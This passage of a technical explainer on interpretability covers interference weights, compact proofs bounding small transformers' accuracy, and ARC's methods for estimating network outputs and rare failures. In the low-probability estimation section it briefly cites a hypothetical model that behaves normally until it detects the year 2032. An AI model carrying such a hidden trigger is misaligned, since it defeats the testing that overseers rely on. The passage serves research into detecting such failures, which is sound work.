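The token "IN" is a clear example. Its largest direct weight to an output score favors "utions", as if to complete a word, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The extra c therefore never applies, and the logarithm is negative for any positive c, so removing this weight can only lower the training loss. The weight does very little harm because other paths outweigh it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective weights, which favor plausible capitals such as the final "E" of ACETYLCHOLINE.

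Large weights aren't always misleading. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and those weights are quite helpful. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script, and those weights are ineffective or harmful.

In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and most of the rest were slightly harmful. Many of these estimates are too uncertain to show whether the weight helps or harms. The helpful effects added up to about 13 times the harmful ones. The most effective weights of every type were all helpful.

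### What happened when the weights were removed

Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. The last column below gives an upper bound on the removed weights' total effectiveness, calculated from the paper's reported cutoffs.

| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Most that the removed weights' effectiveness could add up to (nats) |
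|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 | 0.0014 |
| 70% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 85% | 0.070 | 0.052 |

The intact model's loss is 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly. Removing 70% of the weights loses only about 0.2% of that improvement. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. But the remaining 30% is still about 99 million of the 331 million weights, and the model became much worse when only 1% remained. That 1% is about 3.3 million weights, roughly the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a sparser description would come from a different choice of units, not from a better score for the same weights.

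The last row of the table suggests that weights can matter more together than separately. Even if every removed weight had been as effective as its cutoff allowed, their separate effects would have added up to 0.052 nats, but removing them together raised the loss by 0.070 nats. Some of the excess may have another cause, because effectiveness estimates the change in predictions, not the change in loss.

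Weights can easily have joint effects because effectiveness grows with the square of a weight's contribution. Suppose 100 weights contribute to the same score on the same inputs, and each has an effectiveness of one millionth of a nat. Removing them all raises the loss by about 0.0001 nats if their signs are independent and 0.01 nats if their signs agree. If they cancel exactly, removing them all leaves the loss unchanged, although removing half might raise it.

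Turner and colleagues found that a feature for detecting line breaks in code has its largest positive weights from positions in the text, which seem irrelevant to that task. The same positions also affect the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel, so their sum is roughly constant. Removing only one of them would make the feature depend on position.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested joint removal in a larger model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which were in use, and trained a second network to predict which pieces matter at each position in a text. On average, about 205 pieces mattered at each position. They trained the pieces so that any combination of the unimportant ones could be removed or scaled down, because two pieces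 that cancel each other out can be removed together but not separately.

With all the pieces in place, the loss was 2.72, almost the same as the original model's 2.71. Scaling the less important pieces down by random amounts raised it to 2.84, and deleting all the unimportant ones raised it to 2.94. Random removals are a poor guide to the worst case, because a search for harmful combinations found far more damaging ones. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 nats, and after 320 steps it was 40.2, compared with about 67 when all the weight matrices are set to zero.

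These pieces aren't virtual weights. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether this kind of decomposition separates interference from intended connections in cases where the interference is known.

### New inputs

The scores for effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over the training text, so they can't show that a weight is harmless elsewhere. Suppose a weight adds 3 to the score of a wrong token. If other paths keep that token's probability at one in a million, the weight raises the loss by about a millionth of a nat. On an unusual input where those paths are inactive and the probability is 0.2, it raises the loss by 0.21 nats.

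Training may even leave larger weights between features that never occur together in its data. In another toy model, Olah and colleagues used two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. A random model with one typical size for all weights would not capture this difference, and the largest weights would affect an input that mixed the groups.

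Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are a cause of adversarial examples, which fits the attacks on toy networks and image classifiers described earlier. They think it's likely that alignment research can mostly ignore these weights, but they aren't fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

### Deleting, randomizing or keeping them in a bound

Deleting the interference weights gives a simpler network, but a bound on that network doesn't necessarily hold for the original. Turner and colleagues note that removing a single virtual weight doesn't correspond to an edit of the model's parameters. To apply the bound to the original network, one must also bound how much the deleted weights could have contributed. As with crosstalk in a single reading, the worst case is far larger than the typical one. With 4,096 features in random directions, 256 dimensions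 and ten features active at value 1, the deleted weights typically contribute about 0.2 to a later feature, but they can contribute about 2. They can do so even if deleting them raises the average loss only slightly.

Replacing the weights with independent random numbers of the same size preserves the typical 0.2. The same substitution appears in proofs about small transformers. It gives only a heuristic estimate for the original network, because it discards any cancellation and any tendency for large weights to connect particular pairs of features. It also changes the rank. The original weights have rank at most 256, so their total size is concentrated in fewer directions. In this example, they lengthen some pattern of feature values by a factor of at least 16, while independent random numbers lengthen no pattern by a factor of more than about 8. A pattern that the original weights lengthen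 by a factor of 16 may need thousands of active features, so a limit on k could exclude it.

Keeping every weight leaves no such gap, and it preserves cancellations like the one in the line-break feature. The weights also take little space when stored as products of small matrices, as they are in the model. But the calculation is difficult because a proof has to track millions of small contributions through each nonlinear step. A proof can use less computation by keeping the most effective weights individually and recording only the overall size of the rest, but it must then allow for the possibility that the rest all add up in the same direction.

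## Proving a bound for a small transformer: when small errors compound

Gross and colleagues measured how much such worst-case allowances weaken a proof, using a transformer small enough to test on every possible input. It takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is meant to output the largest. It has one layer, one attention head, 32 dimensions and no MLP. They trained 151 copies from different random starts, and the copies averaged 99.92% accuracy.

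At the last position, the attention head gives each of the four numbers a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. The trained networks give larger numbers higher scores. Each step up in value multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight.

### Shorter proofs with weaker guarantees

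Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given any weights for this kind of network, outputs a number no higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is the record of running that program on one particular network. This record makes up nearly all of the proof, so the program's running time is a good measure of the proof's length.

The longest proof consists of running the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences, which gives its exact accuracy. If each sequence had ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ sequences to check. Stopping early doesn't help much, because checking half of the sequences can prove at most 50% accuracy.

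Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, most of which use knowledge of how the network works to save time. The first saving relies only on the fact that the network gets its answer by attending mostly to one number. The proof then needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right with each possible "other" number separately, it is also right when several of them appear together. This proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average across the 151 networks.

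Even shorter proofs don't involve any combinations of three numbers. They bound parts of the network separately, on the assumption that the worst cases coincide. Among those that still multiply out all the weight matrices, the best guarantees 70.2%. Short proofs tended to give tighter guarantees for networks that fit the simplified description of attention more closely.

### Four matrices and their residuals

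The attention scores form a 64-by-64 matrix, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that the head can attend to. The matrix is a product of four learned matrices,

$$S = E_q\, Q\, K^\top E_k^\top,$$

where the two outer factors represent the numbers and the two inner ones are 32 by 32. A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches vectors in one of its main directions. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the largest singular value of S is about 7,440 and the next is just under 15. One simple pattern therefore accounts for almost all of S: the score rises with the value of the number, whatever the last number is.

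A program can calculate with this pattern using little compute. To deal with the rest, Gross and colleagues split each of the four matrices into one or two main parts and a residual that looks like noise. Multiplying these out gives 36 products. Thirty-five contain at least one main part and take little compute to calculate exactly. The last, R, is the product of the four residuals.

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the largest difference between two entries in the same row of R limits how far the residuals can shift attention from one number to another. Its exact value is 1.85. A one-step difference in value changes the score by about 6.9, so the residuals can offset only about a quarter of a step.

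Computing this exact value requires multiplying out the residuals. Other methods avoid some or all of that work but give weaker bounds.

| Method | Largest possible row difference | Equivalent in steps of value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row differences, dropping signs at one multiplication | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of R | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Largest singular values of the four residuals, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
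| Row differences, dropping signs at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four residuals, multiplied | 2,732 | 396 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Multiplying the four norms assumes the worst case, in which each residual has all its size in a single direction and sends its output in the direction that the next one stretches most. Multiplying the largest singular values assumes only the second of these conditions, so it gives a much smaller bound. Neither condition is close to true here, because the residuals spread their size over many directions.

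The row-difference method uses more detail. For a product of two matrices A and B,

$$(AB)_{ri} - (AB)_{rj} = \sum_\ell A_{r\ell}\,(B_{\ell i} - B_{\ell j}) \;\le\; \sum_\ell |A_{r\ell}|\, \max_{i,j}\,(B_{\ell i} - B_{\ell j}).$$

Taking absolute values discards the signs, so terms that would have canceled add up instead. With the original split, taking absolute values at one multiplication gives a bound of 7.94, about four times the exact value. Removing more of the main directions first lowers the bound to 5.67. Taking absolute values at all three multiplications gives 97, 52 times the exact value, so each multiplication again loosens the bound by a factor of about four.

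When Gross and colleagues changed only how they bounded this term, the average guaranteed accuracy fell from 70.2% with the exact calculation to 67.5% with the best intermediate method and 31.6% with the one requiring the least computation. The last figure is about what we would expect, because if the residuals might offset 14 steps, the proof covers only sequences whose largest number is at least 15 above the others, and those make up about 36% of all sequences.

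A part of the network that barely affects the answer can ruin a proof in the same way. One example is the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses attention. Bounding this path using singular values alone reduced the guarantee to about 0.0003%.

Multiplying four matrices together is easy in a network this small. In AXRP's podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross explains that larger networks are harder because they have nonlinear steps between their matrices. A program can't multiply those matrices together in advance, and considering every way the nonlinear steps might combine can take as much work as running the network on every input.

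### The same effect in two-by-two matrices

A pair of tiny examples shows why sizes alone can't give a tight bound:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest row difference is 0 in the first product and 4 in the second. But the two left-hand matrices have entries of the same magnitude, the same Frobenius norm and the same singular values, so a method that uses only these quantities must give both products the same bound, which must be at least 4. Distinguishing the products requires checking how the signs in one matrix line up with those in the next, which takes most of the computation needed to multiply the matrices.

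The gap widens with larger matrices and more factors. If two 32-by-32 matrices have random entries of +1 and −1, each entry of their product is a sum of 32 terms. Its typical size is √32, or about 5.7, while a bound that ignores signs is 32. After three such multiplications, the typical size is about 181 and the bound is 32,768, which is 181 times as large. If the entries follow a bell curve instead, the ratio is roughly 90. The transformer's ratio of 52 is of the same order, so its residuals behave much more like random matrices than like aligned ones.

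### Replacing the residuals with random matrices

Gross and colleagues tested this resemblance by replacing the entries of each residual, which roughly follow a bell curve, with random values and recalculating the largest row difference. In a sample of 100, the average was 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, whether they reshuffled the actual entries or drew new ones from a bell curve. The network's own value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so its residuals aren't just noise.

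The excess comes from larger errors in the rows and columns for large numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that the training data is responsible. When the largest number in a random sequence is 60, the second largest is about 15 lower on average, but when the largest is 8, it is only about 2 lower. An error of a given size is therefore less likely to change the answer when the numbers are large, so there is less pressure during training to remove it. One could test this hypothesis by training on sequences in which the gap between the two largest numbers doesn't depend on the largest.

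The replacement test covers only one of the 151 networks, all trained on the same toy task. The evidence about the others is indirect. Their exact row differences averaged 1.99, with a standard deviation of 0.68, but the product of the residuals' largest singular values varied by only about 9% between networks. Purely random residuals would therefore probably have given much more uniform row differences.

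For this network, assuming random residuals would underestimate the error by 29%, while the row-difference proof that needs the least computation overestimates it by a factor of 52. The random assumption is much closer, but it can't guarantee an upper bound. Random residuals would rarely produce an error above 1.7, but the network's actual error is larger than that.

These residuals resemble feature crosstalk in that many small terms add up to a total that depends on their signs. But crosstalk comes from other active features, while a residual is whatever remains of a weight matrix after researchers remove the parts they understand. It can include useful structure that nobody has recognized, and its size depends on how much the researchers remove. The model represents 64 numbers in 32 dimensions, so some of the residual may well be crosstalk between numbers, but the experiment doesn't separate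 that crosstalk from the rest.

### Removing the noise or relaxing the guarantee

In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross calls unstructured noise the remaining bottleneck for these proofs. *Compact Proofs* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) lists fine-tuning, heuristic arguments and sampling as ways to deal with it.

Fine-tuning would train the network a little further to shrink the residuals until they are harmless even when they align. The row-difference bound that takes the least compute is proportional to the product of the four residuals' sizes, so shrinking each by a factor of 2.7 would reduce the bound from 97 to about 1.85. The guarantee would then apply to the fine-tuned network instead of the original.

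Fine-tuning to suppress noise works only when the noise serves no purpose. On AXRP, Gross distinguishes this from noise produced by circuits doing useful work elsewhere, which fine-tuning can't simply suppress. This second kind is closer to feature crosstalk. Random directions in many dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular, but certifying this requires checking every pair. Gross suggests rearranging the network so that its directions follow a systematic rule with a guarantee, much like the prime-factor rule in Linsefors and Bushnaq's hand-built networks.

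One could instead calculate only a random sample of R's entries. If 300 sampled entries are all small, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all entries are large. But R has 4,096 entries, so about 40 could still be large, and a worst-case input might depend on those. Sampling also saves work only for much larger matrices. Gross considers it promising but has not worked out how to combine samples when several paths through a network share the same matrices. A heuristic estimate would weaken the guarantee further.

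### Finding the missing structure

A third reply is that apparent noise may be structure that nobody has understood yet. Gross and colleagues doubt that this is always so. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why errors don't build up, and cite the random networks of Hänni and colleagues as an example. Still, two later projects obtained useful bounds by finding more structure.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a transformer that adds two numbers, a and b, and outputs the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what its 512 neurons compute together, but only by running every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own phase φ, and that the weights from the neuron to the possible answers c form a wave with phase 2φ. For each of a few frequencies ω, the neurons together approximate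 the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(\omega c+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\omega(a+b-c)),$$

which is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle of the area under the curve.

This explanation gives an error bound that covers every input at once and can be computed in time proportional to the number of neurons. For the nonlinear part of the calculation, the curve's slope is never more than 2, so within a rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. The bound adds up these differences, along with small deviations from the exact phases.

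For the network's four frequencies, the bound on the relative error is between 48% and 70%, while the actual error is between 3% and 5%. Compounding errors explain much of the gap. The rectangles are crowded and overlap in some places and are too sparse in others. The errors from neighboring crowded and sparse areas partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently.

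The explanation also doesn't fit every network. Of 151 networks trained from different starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Those 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total. For 82% of these, the neurons approximated the integral to within 10%, and the median error bound was 40%.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtained much tighter bounds on another task. Their networks take two reorderings of five objects and output the result of applying one after the other. There are 120 reorderings, which gives 14,400 possible inputs. Previous researchers had noticed that each neuron responds identically to every reordering within certain sets. That is correct but leaves many details of the weights open, and a proof has to allow for the worst case of each. Proofs based on that explanation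 alone could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks.

Wu and colleagues worked out how the network's neurons work together. In a network that follows their explanation exactly, changing the inputs only relabels the outputs, so one run is enough to check whether it gets all 14,400 inputs right. Their program builds this idealized network from the real one and checks how far the real outputs can differ from the ideal ones. If the difference is smaller than the right answer's margin over the others, the real network must be right too. This method took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

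The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and 0% for roughly half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with failed bounds deviated from the explanation in one of two ways. For example, some lacked neurons that the explanation requires. In the 55 networks without either deviation, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The failed bounds therefore pointed to networks that the researchers didn't yet understand. A bad bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, though, because the proof may be looser than necessary.

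### Proofs from crosscoder features

Nobody has a formula that describes a language model's whole computation, so Gross is trying to build proofs from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all layers at once. Each of its dictionary entries describes one feature across the whole network.

The proof first records which features are active in each text, and how strongly, then calculates the loss the model would have if the crosscoder were exact. Next, it has to bound the difference between the crosscoder and the real model. Features interact at nonlinear steps, so a program can't simply run each feature through the network separately and add up the errors. It has to bound the interaction between every pair, which takes about n² runs of the network for n features. For 100,000 features that is ten billion runs, which saves work only if the texts contain many more tokens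 than that.

The errors that compound here come from interference between features. Suppose 100 features are active. If the program handles each one separately, it has to treat the other 99 as errors that could each be as large as the signal. Working with pairs lets it compare each feature's effect on a neuron with that of the strongest active feature. If a neuron responds mainly to one feature, the other effects will be small. But the proof still has to add up 99 of them as though they all had the same sign, which gives about ten times their typical total if the signs are independent.

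Gross described this as work in progress and gave no bounds for a language model. Even if the bounds are loose, the size of each pair's error would show where the assumption of separate features fails. Researchers could then check groups of three or four features there, though this would make the proof longer, or study that part of the network more closely.

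## Estimating a network's average output without running it

Proofs about small transformers lose most of their strength because they must allow for small errors all adding up in the same direction. Researchers at ARC accept a weaker answer than a proof so that they can ignore that possibility. They try to estimate a network's average output over random inputs from its weights alone, treating quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a relation between them. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs, so their methods have to do better than sampling.

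### The presumption of independence

Christiano and colleagues call this default the presumption of independence, and they want to build it into a program called a heuristic estimator. The estimator would always return a best guess and revise it when given a new argument, whereas a proof checker needs a complete proof before it can return a result. The researchers list six properties a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and know of no program that has all six.

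A guess of this kind can be wrong by chance. The rule for twin primes predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, so finding none would not be very surprising. The guess can also be wrong because of an unnoticed relation. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other known corrections mostly lower the estimate, and together the corrections raise the predicted number of twin primes by about 30%. The probabilities that such an estimator reports cover only errors due to chance, not errors due to a missed relation.

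### Two neurons that cancel

A tiny network shows how much a missed relation can matter. Its input x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Two neurons each compute ReLU(x), with outputs a and b. A neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a − b), which is always 0 because a and b are always equal.

Now suppose we estimate its average by treating a and b as independent. Each has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The mean of a − b is 0, which is correct because means subtract whether or not the quantities are independent. But the variances of independent quantities add, so under this assumption a − b has variance 0.68 and standard deviation 0.83. If we also treat a − b as Gaussian, its average after the ReLU is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), which gives 0.33 instead of 0.

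The estimate left out the covariance of a and b. Because the two are identical, their covariance equals their variance, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b) = 0.34 + 0.34 - 0.68 = 0.$$

With no variance left, the estimate is 0, as it should be.

Adding the covariance doesn't always help. If the later neuron computes ReLU(a + b), its true average is 0.80. The estimate is 0.87 if we assume independence and 0.97 if we include the covariance. The covariance is correct, but including it widens the bell curve and puts more of it below zero, even though a + b is never negative. To do better, we would need to know how lopsided the distribution of a + b is.

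Christiano and colleagues expect that correct arguments can make even an ideal estimator less accurate. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. Somebody then proves that the first is +1, which raises the guess to 1. If the other two are −1, the sum is −1, and the new guess is off by 2 instead of 1. Someone who wants to mislead the estimator can usually do so by choosing which correct arguments to give it.

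### Cumulant propagation

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (ARC, May 2026) gives an algorithm that applies these ideas to wide networks with random weights. Each layer has m neurons, the inputs are m independent numbers from a bell curve, and the weights are independent random numbers with variance 2/m. The algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output.

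Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the distribution is from Gaussian. The method carries the cumulants through the network one layer at a time, up to some maximum order K.

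For K = 2, the algorithm starts from the inputs, whose means μ are all 0 and whose covariance matrix Σ is the identity. Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes these to

$$\mu \to W\mu, \qquad \Sigma \to W\Sigma W^\top,$$

which is exact. The ReLU step requires an approximation. The algorithm treats the values entering the ReLUs as jointly Gaussian, with the means and covariances it has just calculated. The new mean and variance of each neuron then follow from a standard formula. For two different neurons i and j, the new covariance is approximately

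$$\Sigma_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that neuron i's input is positive. The algorithm repeats both steps for every layer, and the means at the output are its estimate.

This works because each neuron's input is a sum of m contributions with random weights, which makes it nearly Gaussian. The higher cumulants shrink as the network gets wider, and tracking them up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/m^K. But cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, such as variances, can stay large at any width, so the algorithm calculates them more carefully. When the researchers removed this treatment, the error stopped shrinking as the networks grew wider.

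The rule for covariances is accurate only when they are small. It works well in a wide random network, where the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√m. The two neurons in the example above have identical inputs, with covariance 1, and the rule gives their outputs a covariance of 0.25 instead of 0.34. Using 0.25 lowers the estimate of the final output from 0.33 to only 0.17. Training could produce two identical neurons in a wide layer, though independent random weights almost never do.

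### Cost and accuracy

Running a network once takes on the order of m² operations, and reaching a mean squared error of ε² takes about 1/ε² runs, so sampling takes on the order of m²/ε² operations. The best version of cumulant propagation takes on the order of m/ε² operations if the depth is fixed and ε² is at most of order 1/m². In wide enough networks, it therefore takes fewer operations than sampling by a factor of m, up to constants.

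The factor comes from a compact way to store the cumulants. The cumulants of order K form a table with m^K entries, and multiplying it by the weights would normally take m^(K+1) operations. The compact form reduces this to m^K when K is at least 3. Sampling needs m^(K+2) operations to reach the same error of 1/m^K, so the saving at exactly that accuracy is a factor of m². A slightly stricter target requires the next order of cumulants, which reduces the saving to m, the factor the theorem guarantees. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the evidence for ReLUs comes from experiments.

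Those experiments used networks with up to 256 neurons per layer. At that width and with four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to order four. The researchers conjecture that the method's error grows like (L/m)^K for L hidden layers, while sampling's error doesn't depend on depth. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code often does worse than sampling when the two are compared by running time.

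The method has a larger advantage for rare events. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure might never appear in a sample. To test rare events in random networks, the ARC researchers replaced the last ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3.

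Cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. In that many runs, sampling would have about a 1% chance of producing the event even once. Estimates that assumed a bell curve with the right mean and variance were less accurate, so tracking third-order cumulants helped. For extremely small probabilities, no method was much better than guessing zero.

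These results show that many small correlations can be manageable without allowing for the worst case, if they are no more structured than those random weights produce. The results don't measure interference between features, because networks with random weights haven't learned any features.

### What training breaks

Training selects weights for their joint effect, so it can create a large high-order correlation while all the lower-order ones remain small. Suppose three neurons each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third output is always the product of the other two. Any two are independent, so every covariance is zero. But all three are +1 together a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if they were fully independent. A later neuron that computes ReLU(sum − 2) therefore has an average output of ¼, twice the estimate that assumes independence.

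Tracking every such correlation isn't practical, because a layer with 4,096 neurons has more than 11 billion groups of three and far more groups of four. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the estimator "advice", extra data identifying which correlations to track. It compares the plan to a proof by induction. The existing algorithm can handle the random weights that every network starts with, and each training step would then come with an update to the advice. The researchers don't yet have a method for making these updates.

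In one experiment, the researchers trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using the gradient of the estimated loss instead of a sampled loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights moved away from random values.

That advice could take the form of a more structured distribution of weights, chosen so that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. For example, the distribution could fix the main pattern in each weight matrix and leave the rest random. Gross and colleagues in effect tried this when they substituted random residuals for their transformer's real ones, but the random residuals lacked a pattern found in the real ones. A better distribution would include that pattern too.

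The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) justifies the proposal by arguing that any structure that misleads an estimator should also allow a shorter description of the weights. The advice would then be a compressed description of the weights, and a method designed for random networks could handle whatever the description leaves unspecified.

The researchers doubt that the proposal works quite as stated. A network might begin by applying a one-way function (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) to its own weights. The result could have a simple structure that determines everything the network does next, while the weights look random. The advice would then need to describe the function's result instead of the weights. It is also unclear whether a program could find a compressed description as quickly as training finds the weights.

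### Training only the second layer

ARC has made more progress on a simpler case, a network with two layers of weights and a very wide hidden layer between them. Training changes only the second layer of weights and leaves the first random. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work here, because the second layer's weights can make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones.

The researchers instead approximate the network's output, before its final activation function, as a polynomial in the inputs, and use the polynomial's coefficients as the advice. The coefficients fit within the allowed length as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the width of the hidden layer, and the researchers believe a program could learn them during training. The cumulants of the output are then infinite sums of products of these coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough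 time to approximate the sums by brute force. For hidden layers that are large but not enormous, the researchers were still looking in 2025 for an efficient way to recognize negligible terms.

### The matching sampling principle

The conjecture behind this work, called the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that allows a "mechanistic" estimator to be at least as accurate as sampling in the same computing time. The comparison is averaged over randomly chosen questions about the network, because with a single question the explanation could simply contain the answer.

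"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) gives the rule of thumb that a mechanistic estimator should never assume that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. The estimator may still run the network on some inputs. Suppose its default estimate of the output is 0 for each of 2ⁿ inputs, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs it tries. Unless there is a reason to expect 1 on the other inputs, the estimate of the average should rise only to 100/2ⁿ, while sampling would give 1.

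The explanation has to describe structure, but not coincidences. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, and a simple argument predicts 50%. If the difference arises because several gates share inputs, the explanation should describe the sharing. If instead just ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, the explanation only needs to identify those ten bits. The estimator can then find the 49% by trying all the combinations.

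The conjecture is useful only if somebody can find the explanations. A stronger version therefore requires a program that uses data from training to build the explanation, with about as much compute as the training itself. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less than 50% likely that finding them is not much harder than finding the phenomena. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

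David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, is more skeptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argues that an explanation of limited length has to leave most things out, and that nobody knows how to make a search keep the right ones. In a 2026 reply, Christiano says that the plan has changed. A single explanation roughly as large as the network should now be enough to answer typical questions about it, while the estimator uses its computing time to work out unimportant details. A very specific question may still need its own advice.

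The reply is clearer about what would count as failure, but little evidence supports it so far. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't fully understand even one nontrivial case of turning structure into advice, and calls continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag". ARC's *AlgZoo* offers trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters as test cases. Its standard for explaining a network is a mechanistic estimate of the network's loss.

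Deep random networks also remain difficult. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve on the published algorithm and offered at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest began with random ReLU networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers. At that depth, the published method can do worse than sampling. Contestants may use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, describes trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

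### What one can estimate about leftover crosstalk

Researchers who have described a trained network's main features and circuits may want to estimate the effect of the crosstalk their description leaves out. How well they can do so depends on whether that crosstalk is random, has structure they can describe, or has structure with no short description.

Crosstalk is easiest to handle when it is random given a short description, because the estimator can treat it as a fresh draw from the distribution that the description specifies. For the 50-neuron network that computes 100 ReLUs, the description could specify the regular codes with few large overlaps, which performed nearly as well as the trained one. The estimator can then estimate average losses, the typical size of errors and, to some extent, the probability of rare failures. The particular network will still differ from the estimate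 by chance, but an estimator with more computing time can replace some of the random terms with their actual values.

When crosstalk has structure that can be described, the estimate is wrong until the advice includes that structure. The canceling neurons are a small example, and the line-break feature in the one-layer language model is a larger one. An estimator that treated that feature's two canceling contributions as independent would predict errors that don't occur. Once the advice includes the relation between them, the estimator can make the same kinds of estimate as for random crosstalk.

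For text, part of the relevant structure is in the data. When "December" raises the reading of "Christmas", the interference helps only because the two words occur together, and nobody can deduce that from the weights alone. ARC plans to learn such facts about the inputs from samples while still analyzing the network itself mechanistically.

Researchers can look for missing structure by comparing an estimate with ordinary sampling. A few runs of the two-neuron network would all give 0, which is hard to reconcile with an estimated average of 0.33. This check misses correlations that matter only on inputs too rare to appear in the sample. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) suggests also testing whether an estimator can predict its own errors. If it can, its estimates leave out some structure.

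Structured crosstalk with no short description would be the worst case for these methods, because its exact arrangement would matter and nobody could summarize it. Random weights have no short description either, but an estimator needs only their overall statistics. The matching sampling principle implies that the worst case doesn't occur in a way that affects typical questions, but the principle is unproved. If it is false, sampling would still give good estimates of common outcomes, but only an upper bound on the probability of rare ones. If a failure never occurs in N independent runs, one can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/N.

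A short description might also exist but be impossible to find from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient method can learn anything from the code beyond what running it would reveal. The original program would be a good description of the scrambled one, but only people who had already seen it could use it. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives this as a reason to watch a network throughout training instead of analyzing it only at the end.

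An accurate estimate does not bound the worst case. ARC's theorem limits the mean squared error over random draws of the weights, so the error for a particular network can be much larger. The estimated quantity is also an average over inputs. As with the hand-built random codes, someone who chooses the active features can make the crosstalk many times larger than usual. If such inputs caused a catastrophe, a correct estimate of the average would hardly change, because random inputs almost never include them.

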